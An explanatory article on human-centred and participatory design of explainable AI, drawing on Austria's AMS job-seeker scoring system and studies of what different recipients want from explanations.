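# Participatory and human-centred design of explainable AI systems

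## What an explanation of an AI system is, and who receives it

Explainable AI covers methods and research that aim to make an AI system's behaviour or outputs understandable to people. Much of the field developed around systems that learn from data, because such a system can be right most of the time without anyone, including its programmers, being able to see how it reached a particular result. Human-centred design starts from the needs, tasks and limits of the people concerned and tests the result with them. In participatory design, the people who will live or work with a system also take part in decisions about it. Both traditions are older than explainable AI, and they matter to it because an explanation that serves one recipient well may be of little use to another.

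### A score for job-seekers

The people who receive an explanation of an AI system can differ greatly, as a scoring system in Austria illustrates. In October 2018 the country's Public Employment Service (Arbeitsmarktservice, AMS) announced that a computer would estimate each job-seeker's chances of finding work, and that the estimate would guide how much help the person got. Work on the system, called AMAS, had begun in 2015 or 2016. AMS tested it from November 2018 and planned to make it compulsory for its counsellors on 1 January 2021, but it never went into regular use.

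Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) listed the system's inputs in its judgment *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023): age group, sex, citizenship (by group of countries), education, health impairment, care duties, occupational group, previous career, the state of the regional labour market, and how long the person's case had been open. The system used these to calculate two probabilities, which AMS described in an April 2019 letter to the Ombud for Equal Treatment, a public body that deals with discrimination (*Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus*, 2019). The first was the probability of at least 90 days in unsubsidised work within the next 210 days, and the second was the probability of at least 180 days within the next 720. Job-seekers with at least 66 per cent on the first went into a group with high chances, those with 25 per cent or less on the second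 went into a group with low chances, and everyone else went into a middle group.

AMS wanted to spend the most on the middle group. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, an analysis of the official documents by researchers in Vienna and Michigan, reports that in AMS's experience expensive programmes did little for the hiring chances of the other two groups. The paper predicted that the low group would receive less support, but AMS told the ombud that people in this group could choose an external centre with counselling at least twice as intensive as usual.

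The model's calculation is simple enough to follow by hand. Synthesis Forschung, a Vienna research firm, developed the model, and *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018), a public document by its staff, describes the method. The model is a logistic regression. It adds up the fixed coefficients for a person's characteristics to get a sum *s*, then converts *s* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). In the published example, the coefficient for women was −0.14. AMS put the average chance of the comparison group, young Austrian men with no more than compulsory schooling, at 54 per cent, which corresponds to a sum of about 0.16. Changing only the sex lowers the sum to 0.02 and the probability to between 50 and 51 per cent. The complete system had 96 such models, one for each combination of the two probabilities, four populations (people with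 a full employment record and three groups with gaps in theirs) and twelve points in the life of a case.

In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority prohibited the system from the start of 2021 unless AMS could show a proper legal basis. The courts disagreed for five years, until the Federal Administrative Court ruled on 1 September 2025 that the system did not breach the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). AMS had already deleted everything in autumn 2020, and its head said that it would not revive the project, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

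### Who asks, and what they ask

The developer of such a model needs an explanation to find faults. Synthesis Forschung would want to see the coefficients of all 96 models, the effect of moving a cut-off, and the errors for each subgroup of job-seekers. The public document partly met this need. For some populations, it gave the precision (the share of people in a predicted group who turned out to belong there), which was 80 to 84 per cent for the high group and 81 to 91 per cent for the low group. The document was a poor explanation for anybody else. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* found that it described the logistic transformation in minute detail but never properly defined variables such as "health impairment".

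The counsellor is the decision-maker, who uses the system's output to decide. AMS left the final say with its counsellors and expected them to correct the score where it was wrong, so they need to know when to distrust it. The coefficients help little with this, and a list of what the model leaves out is more useful. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof named motivation, capacity for self-help, addiction, debts and housing among the omissions. AMS compared early versions of the forecasts with its counsellors' own assessments. The two differed in one case out of four, and the counsellors tended to be slightly more pessimistic. In each of those cases, someone would have had to judge whether the forecast or the counsellor's assessment was missing something. Counsellors are also affected people, since the system would have changed their work.

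A job-seeker who receives a score is a decision subject, a person about whom someone makes an AI-assisted decision. AMS planned for counsellors to tell job-seekers the most important factors behind their score and, if the counsellor departed from it, the reasons. But nobody can change most of these factors. A 52-year-old woman learns that her age and sex lowered her score, but not what to do next. AMS also gave its staff a sheet on talking to clients, which prepared them for different kinds of questions, such as why the agency may use these data at all, and for demands to delete the score. A later study asked people directly what they would want to know about the system.

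Regulators ask about the whole system and how it is used. The ombud sent AMS twenty questions, including where the data came from, why there were deductions for all women, how the errors split between people rated too high and too low, what training the counsellors had, and whether written rules existed for disputes. The data protection authority was concerned about the legal basis and the possibility that a counsellor might in some cases rely on the score alone. Explaining a single score could not settle either concern. The digital-rights group epicenter.works asked for the source code, and the reply from AMS (2019) began by naming the open-source programs that the developer used.

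### The forms an explanation can take

A feature attribution measures how much each input contributed to an output. In a logistic regression, the coefficients give this directly, such as the −0.14 for women. For a model with millions of parameters, attribution techniques have to estimate it, for instance by changing one input at a time and recording how much the output changes.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the system to produce a different output. For example, an Austrian job-seeker might have been told that another six months of employment in the past four years would have put them in the middle group. Its usefulness to the recipient depends on whether they can influence or dispute the factor it identifies.

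Explanation by similar examples shows past cases that resemble the current one. A counsellor would see the records and outcomes of a few past clients of the same age group, occupation and career, and could judge whether they are comparable to the current client.

Rules describe the model's behaviour as conditions, such as "if a person is over 50, has a health impairment and has not worked recently, their chances are low". If the model is too complicated to describe this way, a technician can train a simpler substitute, perhaps a short decision tree, to imitate its outputs. People then read the substitute, which is only as good as the match between its outputs and the original's.

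Documentation of data and performance describes where the data came from, what the system is for, and how often it is right and for whom. AMS reported that its predictions were correct for at least 80 per cent of people in the high group and 85 per cent in the low group. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, ran the published model on data about young job-seekers in Vienna and found that it misclassified about 30 per cent of them. The figures do not directly contradict each other, since AMS counted only the two outer groups and the later test covered only young people in one city. But the second figure would have been much more useful to a counsellor in Vienna with a client of 23, although AMS intended to keep under-25s in the middle group whatever their score.

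Language models, which generate text, have added explanations in prose. A user can ask a model to give reasons for its answer, and many models also produce a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that comes before the answer. Both read like reports of how the model produced the answer, but the way a model generates text does not guarantee that these reports are accurate.

Explanations that sound plausible but don't describe how a system made its decision predate today's models. Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, described a system that gave spoken-style reasons for the moves of a program playing the video game *Frogger*, in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. They collected over 2,000 explanations from 60 people who explained each move as they played, and used them to train a neural network to translate game situations into similar sentences. One version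 of the network received only the small window around the frog on which the playing program based its moves. Another received the whole screen, including things the program had not taken into account. Viewers could tell the two styles of explanation apart and, where the context allowed, preferred the more detailed reasons. Ehsan and Riedl acknowledged that their method gives up an accurate view of the decision process in return for a quick and readable answer. This is harmless for someone watching a game, but a job-seeker who wanted to dispute a score would be disputing reasons that the system never used.

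### One output or the whole model

An explanation in any of these forms can be local or global. A local explanation concerns one output, for example why a particular job-seeker scored 24 per cent, while a global explanation concerns the model as a whole, for example how it scores women. The Austrian system shows why one cannot simply infer a global explanation from a local one. In the example that set off the public row, being a woman lowered the score. AMS replied to the ombud that this held for most starting situations, but that in cases of long unemployment the models raised women's scores, because women in that position had found work more often than the comparison group. A local explanation that was true for one woman would thus have been false for another, and only a view across the 96 models would have revealed this.

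Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some models are interpretable in themselves because a person can follow the calculation from input to output, as with a short list of coefficients. Others need a post-hoc explanation, produced by a separate technique that describes or approximates the model. Unlike an interpretable model's own formula, a post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model, so the choice matters most where people will act on the reasons or contest them.

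The Austrian regression was a less clear example of an interpretable model than it seemed. Achterhold and colleagues note that, as later became clear, the published regression was meant to represent the procedure in use, a stratification that sorted people into groups with the same combination of characteristics. AMS told the ombud that there were about 29,000 such combinations. The formula the public argued about was therefore closer to a substitute model, and a reader who understood every coefficient would still not have understood the system itself directly.

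### Human-centred and participatory design

No form of explanation is best in general, so someone has to find out what the receivers need. Human-centred design offers a procedure for this. The international standard ISO 9241-210:2019 defines it as an approach to developing interactive systems that aims to make them more usable by concentrating on how people use them and applying knowledge from ergonomics and usability research. The standard uses the term "human-centred" rather than "user-centred" because a system also affects people who never operate it, such as the Austrian job-seeker. Designers study the setting in which people will use the system, specify what those people require, produce a design and test it against the requirements. If the test goes badly, they repeat the earlier steps.

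Ehsan and Riedl carried this thinking into explainable AI in 2020 under the name human-centred explainable AI. They argued that technical work on explanations tended to lose sight of the people receiving them, and asked "explainable to whom?" In their example, the engineer of a self-driving car and its passenger may need quite different explanations of the same braking manoeuvre. They also wanted researchers to examine the social relations around a system and the values its designers unknowingly bring to it, and recommended participatory design as one method for doing so.

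Participatory design has a more political origin. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) traces it to projects in the 1970s in which Scandinavian researchers worked with trade unions. The unions feared that computers would replace skilled workers or strip the skill from their jobs. The researchers proposed treating the computer as a tool for those workers to use rather than a system they had to fit into, and held that employees had a democratic right to influence the technology at their workplace. Designers were to learn about the work from the people who did it, and workers were to learn what the technology could do, so that they could weigh alternatives together. The aim was workplace democracy as well as a more usable product.

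Human-centred design consults people about their needs, while participatory design shares decisions with them. Elmqvist and colleagues criticise much of today's human-centred work on AI for stopping at consultation and treating people as end-users, never as co-designers. In practice there are many degrees between the two. A human-centred project at AMS would have interviewed counsellors and job-seekers about what they needed to understand, and tested screens and wordings with them. A participatory project would have given the same people a vote, or a similar say, on whether sex should be an input, where the cut-offs should lie, and whether to build a score at all. AMS instead opened an internal platform in November 2018 where its staff could ask questions and suggest improvements. Holl and colleagues had published the variables and the estimating function the month before.

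## Why explanations designed by technologists often fail other people

A technology-centred explanation is one chosen because a technique can produce it or because the system's builders find it informative. The public document on the Austrian job-seeker model, which was of little use to anyone but developers, is a fair example. Critics of explainable AI believe that such explanations are common because builders judge an explanation by whether they understand it themselves. Other people have different knowledge and purposes, so an explanation that satisfies the builders can still be useless or misleading to everyone else. Researchers have shown fairly well that few explanations are tested with people other than the builders, but they know less about what goes wrong as a result.

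### Builders as their own audience

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) first made this argument in *Explainable AI*. They borrowed the title image of *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, in which the software designer Alan Cooper blamed bad software on programmers who design for themselves. They expected explainable AI to have the same problem, because the experts who understood a model best were also deciding what counted as a good explanation of it.

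Miller and colleagues reviewed the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. The organisers had asked researchers to send in relevant papers, so the list reflected what the field thought important. Of its 23 entries, Miller and colleagues excluded a review of psychological research and five papers they judged off topic. Of the remaining 17, four evaluated their explanations with data on human behaviour, ten did not, and three were reviews or position papers with nothing to evaluate. Only five of the 17 clearly drew on research into how people explain things to each other.

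The scan was small, and Miller and colleagues called it merely illustrative. It is also indirect evidence, because a paper without a human study does not show how the researchers decided that their explanations were good. They may have relied on more than their own taste. For example, Miller and colleagues noted that Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed a well-known technique for explaining classifiers, cited no social science but had run experiments to learn how people judge explanations.

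Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about their use of explanation techniques in a recent project. Respondents could give several reasons for their choice of method. About 53 per cent said they had chosen it because it was easy to implement or well documented, 47 per cent because it was popular, and 29 per cent because rigorous research supported it. Some 44 per cent had trouble explaining the results to end users, and only 12 per cent had run a user study.

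The same survey also supports a reply to the critics, since three quarters of its respondents said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, often in understanding their data or finding faults in a model. People who liked explanations may have been more willing to answer, but developers do need them. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, list developers as recipients of explanations alongside doctors, auditors and patients, and recommend giving developers technical detail that would be of no use to a patient. An explanation that only engineers understand fails only when it is offered to other people. Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly criticise methods presented as helping particular users, but not research on the internals of models that aims at scientific understanding.

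### How often researchers test explanations with people

Eight years after the Melbourne scan, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, repeated the exercise on a far larger scale. They spent three months with a professional librarian refining a search of Scopus, a database of academic literature. The search returned 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts used terms such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning". Of these, 253 also contained a phrase about testing with people. They read these 253, discarded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the 18,254, included some kind of human study.

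The true share is almost certainly higher. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it missed any paper that mentioned its human study only in the main text. It also looked only for "human", "user" or "end-user" just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Neither "user study" nor "participants" was on the list, so an abstract that reported a user study with 60 participants would have been missed unless it also used one of the listed phrases. The total of 18,254 is also generous, since it includes papers by scientists who use explanations to make discoveries and can check the results against their own knowledge. Suh and colleagues accept that such work may not need a wider test with people. They also point out that even if their search had missed nine studies out of ten, the share would be only 7 per cent.

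Other counts are higher. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, and 11 per cent of the papers reported user studies. When the researchers answered 25 of the questions themselves, they agreed with the model on 88 per cent. They left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where such studies are more common. An earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, cited by Suh and colleagues, found that one in five included an evaluation with users. On the Melbourne reading list, four of the 14 papers that had something to evaluate did so with users, although Suh and colleagues mistakenly report that this scan found no human testing. The share depends heavily on which papers are counted, but it is below a third in all three counts.

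Not all of the studies were done well. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not say how many people took part. Many tested systems meant for pilots, doctors or security experts on college students, and some relied on two or three specialists. Suh and colleagues also found evaluations that only asked people whether they thought the output was explainable, or had them compare it with an alternative full of grammatical errors.

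An explanation that has not been tested with people may still be good. Miller and colleagues did not want a behavioural experiment in every paper, and they accepted tests without people as valid, especially early in development. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of faulty explanations in credit scoring. An explanation may cite stable employment when the model does not use that factor. SHAP, a popular feature-attribution technique, relies on random sampling, so two runs on the same case may identify different factors as important. A developer can find both faults by computer, and should do so before asking people to test the explanations.

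Such checks cannot show whether a rejected applicant understands the reasons or can act on them. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that researchers first observe people doing a specific task with explanations, then test whether an automatic score predicts how well they do. Only a score that predicts their performance could replace tests with people, and only for that task.

### What people expect of an explanation

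Builders who cannot run experiments could still start from social science research. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that most AI researchers were unaware of the main findings.

One finding is that explanations are contrastive. A person who asks why something happened usually expected something else to happen, so "Why P?" means "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is known as the foil. Miller and colleagues give the example of a man who opens a window and, when asked why, answers that he was hot. This is a good answer for a person who expected him to leave the window shut. It is a poor answer for a person who wondered why he had not switched on the air conditioning, since the heat was an equally good reason to do that, or why the woman sitting nearer the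 window had not opened it, since his being hot has no bearing on what she did.

The Austrian scores would raise the same problem. Suppose a 52-year-old woman is placed in the low group and asks why, thinking of a female friend of the same age who is in the middle group. A feature attribution might correctly list her age and sex as the largest deductions, but this wouldn't answer her question, because both deductions apply to her friend too. She needs to know what differs between them, perhaps her longer gap in employment.

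Contrastive questions can be easier to answer than open ones because the explainer needs only the difference between two cases and can leave out the causes they share. But people rarely state their foil, the case they are comparing against, and Miller and colleagues admit that it may be hard for a system to elicit. A builder who does not ask is likely to use their own foil. A developer hunting for errors, for example, might compare the system's output with the correct output, which a job-seeker has no way of knowing.

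People also rarely expect an explanation to list every cause, and settle for one or two. According to research that Miller and colleagues summarise, they favour causes close to the event over distant ones, but will look further back for an abnormal event or a deliberate human action. Listeners fill in the rest from what they already know. Computers can easily list every factor, but doing so is often a mistake. Martens and colleagues imagine a rejected borrower who receives the 100 most important features behind the decision, when another $200 of income would have been enough to get the loan.

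Finally, explanation is a form of conversation, in which the speaker adjusts to what they think the listener already believes. The philosopher Paul Grice described the rules that speakers generally follow: they say only what they believe, say as much as the listener needs, stay relevant and speak clearly. A listener who is not satisfied can ask again, but most explanation techniques produce a single fixed output. Only about 18 per cent of the papers counted by Moshkovitz and colleagues claimed to study interactive explanations.

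Miller adds that people find statistical reasons unsatisfying unless they come with a cause. This is a problem for explaining systems that learn statistical patterns. Martens and colleagues point out that a rejected borrower may confuse why the system refused the loan with why they are not creditworthy. An explanation of the model answers only the first question, but the borrower may well take it as a judgement of their finances.

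However, the explanations people prefer are not always accurate. Experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, which Miller and colleagues cite, found that people disproportionately favour simple explanations, even over more likely ones. Miller and colleagues suggest that simplicity may be worth pursuing where the main goal is to establish trust. But a designer who gave a simple explanation of a complicated model would be winning trust with an account that is partly wrong.

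Selection also lets the explainer hide things. In another example from Martens and colleagues, a bank tells an applicant that a higher income, a longer job tenure and a smaller loan would together have led to approval. The bank deliberately leaves out that the applicant would also have been approved as a man. The explanation is contrastive, short and true, but it conceals what the applicant would most want to challenge. The social science can therefore guide the form of an explanation, but somebody still has to check its content against the model. The risk of concealment is also a reason to test how well people perform a task with an explanation, as Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend, and not how satisfying they find it.

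### Two groups of readers and three robots

The argument also depends on whether builders and other people read the same explanation differently. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 students on an AI course at an American university with 83 people who knew nothing about programming or AI, recruited from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The two groups were similar in age and education.

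Participants imagined that they were stuck on another planet and depended on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots that made the same moves, sometimes failed, and differed only in their commentary. One robot gave reasons in everyday language. Another just announced its moves, for example "I will move right". The third displayed the controlling program's numerical estimates of how good each available move was. The researchers did not tell participants what the numbers meant or which move each one belonged to. Participants then ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed, how much confidence they inspired, and whether they deserved a second chance after failing.

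Across both groups, the robot that gave reasons did best, with odds of a higher ranking 5.5 times those of the announcing robot. The numerical robot's odds of a higher ranking were about twice as high among the AI students as among the other participants. The students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements, yet thought the numerical robot more intelligent than the announcing one. The participants without AI training preferred the announcing robot to the numerical one on every quality except intelligence, where they showed no preference among the three robots.

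The written comments help explain this. Many students took the numbers as a sign that an algorithm was at work and expected to use them to diagnose failures, but the numbers showed only how the program rated its options, not why it rated them that way. Some people without AI training trusted the numbers because they assumed that anything so hard to understand must come from a superior intelligence. Participants without AI training also used the bare announcements, which the researchers had included as a comparison with no explanatory value, to confirm that the robot was doing what it said it would do.

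The results support the claim that recipients differ. They also suggest that critics overestimate developers by assuming they can tell what is informative to themselves, since the people most likely to become developers saw diagnostic value in numbers they could not interpret. A developer who asks "would this help me?" may misjudge what helps even other developers.

The study is limited because the students were not yet working engineers, and the groups may have differed in more than their AI training. Unlabelled numbers are also an extreme case, since most real interfaces would at least show what a number refers to. Participants gave impressions of imaginary robots but did not use them to make decisions, so the study cannot show whether misplaced faith in numbers leads to worse decisions. Other experiments have examined that question.

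Ehsan and Riedl (2021), in *Explainability Pitfalls*, had already used the robot study to introduce the term "explainability pitfall", meaning a harmful effect of an explanation that its designers neither intended nor expected. Examples include misplaced trust and an inflated idea of what a system can do. Pitfalls differ from dark patterns, which are designs that deliberately trick people into acting against their interests, but anybody who knows about a pitfall can use it as a dark pattern. For instance, a company could add impressive but meaningless numbers to an interface to raise trust.

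Pitfalls also weaken the case for relying on tests without people. Ehsan and Riedl say that pitfalls may become visible only after people have used an explanation and responded in a way its designers did not foresee. The numbers in the robot study were genuine output from the program, and checking their accuracy would have found nothing wrong. Ehsan and Riedl recommend research with a wider range of people, training for designers and users, and explanations that prompt reflection, for example by asking what would happen if a value were different. They did not test these remedies and do not expect them to remove all pitfalls.

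The evidence that every user needs an individual explanation is weak. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024), 149 people reviewed online comments that an AI system had labelled toxic or non-toxic. The interface highlighted the ten words that had most influenced each label and showed their weights. The researchers recorded age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits. Only age and openness to experience were related to how well people actually understood the explanations, and none of the characteristics was related to trust in the system or engagement with the task.

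Nimmo and colleagues question the value of tailoring explanations to such fine distinctions. Their finding contradicts the robot study less than it may seem to, because their participants all had the same job to do and came from an online panel, with no separate group of trained AI students. Purpose and professional training may therefore still matter where personality does not. This is good news for designers, because roles are far easier to identify than personalities.

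### Explanations that nobody uses

Even an explanation that suits its readers may not solve their problem. Upol Ehsan, who led the robot study, describes such a case in The Gradient's *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*. A technology company had built an AI system to help security analysts manage firewalls, which control the traffic into and out of a network. People open ports in a firewall and forget to close them, and over time the open ports become a security risk. The system's recommendations were highly accurate and came with technical explanations, but the analysts hardly used it.

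The team's director assumed that a better model or better explanations in everyday language would solve the problem, and hired Ehsan to provide them. Ehsan instead interviewed and surveyed the people involved, observed them at work, and found that the explanations were not the main obstacle. The analysts, unlike the system, would suffer the consequences of following a wrong recommendation, and they had no legitimate way to contest the system's output. They considered this unfair, and ignoring the system was the safest course.

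They wanted to see how their colleagues had dealt with similar recommendations, including who had done what, when and why. Ehsan calls this social transparency, and reports that use of the system rose steeply after the team added a version of it.

That account is the only evidence for the case. The Gradient does not name the company or give any usage figures, and the person telling the story is the consultant whose approach succeeded. The company never tried the better explanations its director had wanted, so nobody knows whether they would have helped. But the analysts' reason for staying away was specific and had little to do with how the model worked. The company learned it only when somebody asked them, after it had built the system.

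## Finding out what affected people want to know

To find out in advance what an explanation should contain, researchers question people much as Ehsan questioned the security analysts, but more systematically. They recruit people who resemble the explanation's future recipients, show or describe a system to them, and record what they ask. They then code the responses, labelling each question or remark so that they can group and count similar ones. Each step affects the result. For example, a designer and a job-seeker will list different questions, and people given sample questions will ask things that would not otherwise have occurred to them.

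### Nine kinds of question

A question bank is a list of typical questions that people ask about an AI system. The best known is the XAI Question Bank (XAI is short for explainable AI), which Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, compiled at IBM. They started from the techniques. They sorted the existing methods for explaining a model by the form of explanation each produces, and matched them to question types that earlier researchers had collected from users of other kinds of software. To these they added two types that the techniques could also answer, and three that ask for basic facts about the data, the output and the performance. Here are the nine categories, with examples for the Austrian job-seeker score:

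| Category | What a job-seeker might ask |
|---|---|
| Input | Whose records did the system learn from? |
| Output | What does a score of 24 per cent mean, and what follows from it? |
| Performance | How often is the score wrong? |
| How | Which characteristics count in general, and how much? |
| Why | Why did I get 24 per cent? |
| Why not | Why am I not in the middle group? |
| What if | What would my score be if I lived in another region? |
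| How to be that | What is the least that would have to change to put me in the middle group? |
| How to still be this | How much could change and leave me in the same group? |

Liao and colleagues then interviewed 20 IBM employees, mostly designers and user researchers. Each picked an AI product they had worked on and listed the questions its users asked. The interviewer showed them cards with the nine categories only after they had made this list, so that it could reveal gaps in the question bank. The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the categories. Of the rest, 22 made sense for only one product, and 24 led to a group of "other" questions, such as how the system will change over time, what a term means, and what other people's experience with the system has been.

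The designers often ranked "why" questions at the top, and said that users asked them when the system did something unexpected. To the researchers' surprise, the designers repeatedly ranked performance last. Their main reasons were that lay people find accuracy figures hard to interpret, and that a figure from testing may not match what users experience, which could put them off. The second reason explains why a company might withhold the figure, but is weak evidence about whether users want to know it.

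For *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. Eight of them wanted the app to display how confident it was, the sort of figure that IBM's designers had dismissed as unhelpful for deciding what to do.

Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they learned about users only through designers, all from one company, and do not claim a complete account of users' needs. Their question bank lists what practitioners think users ask, and its categories were initially based on the questions that could be answered with the explanation techniques of the time.

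### Job-seekers, counsellors and retirees ask the questions

In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) studied what people whom an AI system would affect want to know about it. They recruited 24 people with little or no experience of AI, through a local employment agency and by approaching residents of a housing complex inhabited mainly by retirees. Twelve considered the Austrian job-seeker score. Six of these were personnel counsellors, and the other six were current or former job-seekers. The remaining twelve considered a wristband for older people in care that raises an alarm after a fall and records sleep, movement and eating. Most of them were retirees, and the group also included two care workers and a doctor.

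Participants read a short description of their system and imagined voting on its adoption in a small citizens' referendum, which gave them a reason to find out more. For 15 minutes they could ask a researcher anything they liked, and the researcher answered aloud from prepared material. For another 15 minutes they could also consult a shortened version of the IBM question bank. Then they wrote yes or no on a ballot modelled on Swiss ballots. Before the questions and after the vote, they rated how well they understood the system, how confident they were in their decision, and what risks and benefits they saw for themselves and for society.

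Five people voted for the job-seeker score and six against it. The twelfth, a counsellor, declined to vote because of concern about how the researchers would use the results. Eleven of the 12 people in the other group voted for the wristband, and a care worker voted against it.

The researchers coded each question under a category of the IBM bank, or created a new category if none fitted. The resulting XAI Novice Question Bank has four parts: data, system specifications, system usage and system context. The last two contain most of the new questions. Participants asked 18 times what the intention behind a system was, mostly about the job-seeker score. They also asked how the organisation would introduce and test it, what the consequences would be, who was responsible, and whether it was right to use it at all. One counsellor explained that some clients open up only after several conversations,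 and asked whether that dialogue would still be possible.

The new question bank has one entry for each type of question, however often people asked it. Responsibility came up four times and misuse twice, once about welfare fraud and once about use by the police. These entries are useful reminders for designers, but the study does not show that many people would ask these questions.

The counts also depend on the prompt. Participants asked close to 400 questions, and the largest group, 187, concerned system specifications such as inputs, errors and logic. Participants asked many of these only after seeing the IBM bank, and some repeated its wording exactly. Most of the 43 questions about data also came in the second round. However, people considering the job-seeker score asked which characteristics it used, and how much each counted, mostly before they had seen the bank, so the designers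 at IBM had been right that lay people want to know this.

Schmude and colleagues conclude that people who see high risks in a system ask why anyone wants to introduce it, while people who see low risks ask how to operate it. Participants saw the wristband as low in risk and high in benefit, and asked about charging it and whether they could shower with it. The wristband drew 30 of the 31 questions about practical operation, while the job-seeker score drew 13 of the 14 about how a system would affect relations between people.

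The explanation is plausible, but the two systems differ in more than risk. A wristband is a familiar object that people can picture wearing, while the score came from an employment agency that participants viewed critically. To isolate the effect of risk, researchers would have to describe the same system to different people as more or less dangerous.

The answers people received shifted their opinions in different directions. One counsellor learned that "regional labour market" was a stand-in for where a person lived, and called it discriminatory. Another came to think the system could save the state money. Ratings of the job-seeker score changed a great deal between the two reports, while ratings of the wristband hardly changed.

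Even a recorded question can be hard to interpret. One participant used wording from the IBM bank to ask how large the training sample was. Another said the sample was presumably large enough, implicitly asking whether the data suited the purpose. Schmude and colleagues suggest asking people why they want a piece of information, since the same words can express an interest in a system's parts, its function or the motives of those who introduced it.

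### Where understanding failed

After half an hour of having their questions answered, most people did not feel that they understood more. Six of the 24 reported a lower understanding than before, and one job-seeker said, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." The lower ratings may be progress, since people had often overrated their understanding at first. One retiree had based a high rating on watching television programmes about AI. Nine people became more confident in their vote, but this did not depend on whether their reported understanding had risen.

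Schmude and colleagues describe three obstacles. Some participants sensed that they were missing something but could not say what, so they could not ask about it. Others wanted someone else to judge, such as their family, the agency's staff or the researcher. One participant asked how the researcher would vote. Deferring to others is a normal way to deal with a complicated subject, but it makes people dependent on whomever they ask. A third group gave up, including one job-seeker who saw little point in understanding the system because they believed it represented the agency's interests anyway.

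A follow-up study showed how serious the last obstacle can be. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) turned their earlier findings into 36 printed sheets on the job-seeker score, each with a question and a short answer. The 43 participants, 12 working alone and 31 in eight groups, received four basic sheets and could request the others. They then answered four questions about a fictional job-seeker, including which group the system would put him in and whether he could appeal.

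Participants requested sheets on the system's context most often, and this was the only category that every group and every individual used. The new participants thus shared the earlier interest in intentions and consequences. But many also considered the inputs and their weights central. In one group, a social counsellor who had at first favoured the system turned against it after seeing that it rated men above women and counted care duties only against women. Two others in the group also changed their votes. Seven of the eight groups decided against the system.

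The two groups of decision subjects, mainly current job-seekers, had the most trouble. None of their eight members got more than two of the four answers right. One said "I'm too stupid for that", and another compared the sheets to letters from a court, in which every word is clear but the meaning is not. The members largely stopped working with the sheets and with each other. The researchers had based the sheets on questions from people with little knowledge of AI, yet the people with the most at stake still found them too hard. Asking people what they want to know identifies topics, but somebody must still test whether the answers are readable.

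Group discussion can also hide what individuals think. One of these two groups jointly rejected the system, but three of its five members then voted for it in a secret ballot.

### How much accuracy people would give up

The people in these studies could ask for information without giving anything up. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) examines what people would choose if a system that explained itself were also wrong more often. It reports on two citizens' juries, held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019, in which members of the public heard expert witnesses, questioned them and deliberated before answering a policy question. The organisers chose 36 people from 451 applicants to resemble the population of England in age, sex, ethnicity, education and employment, and matched jurors' existing views on automated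 decisions to those in a national survey. Each jury had 18 members, who sat for five days and received £500.

The jurors compared three imaginary systems. System A gave a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert. System B matched the expert and gave a partial explanation, which meant that people knew which factors mattered but not how. System C was more accurate than the expert and gave no explanation. The jurors voted on which system to use in each of four settings:

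| Setting | A: full explanation | B: partial explanation | C: no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In healthcare, jurors thought mainly of lives saved and kidneys not wasted. One remarked, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". But job applicants could use an explanation to improve their chances next time, and several jurors thought an offender could use one in rehabilitation. Some also questioned what accuracy meant outside medicine. They did not believe there was always one best person for a job, and suspected that the data behind recruitment and criminal justice systems were subjective or biased.

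The organisers' choice of witnesses may have contributed to the large difference between the settings. The witnesses for the medical cases included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, while the other two cases had recruitment staff and criminal justice experts. No rejected applicant or former defendant described what it was like to receive no reason. The vote on recruitment was also less consistent than the total suggests, because 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose system B while the Manchester jurors split evenly among the three systems. The jurors also had to accept a trade-off between accuracy and explainability that does not always exist. Van der Veer and colleagues note that a simple model is sometimes about as accurate as a complex one.

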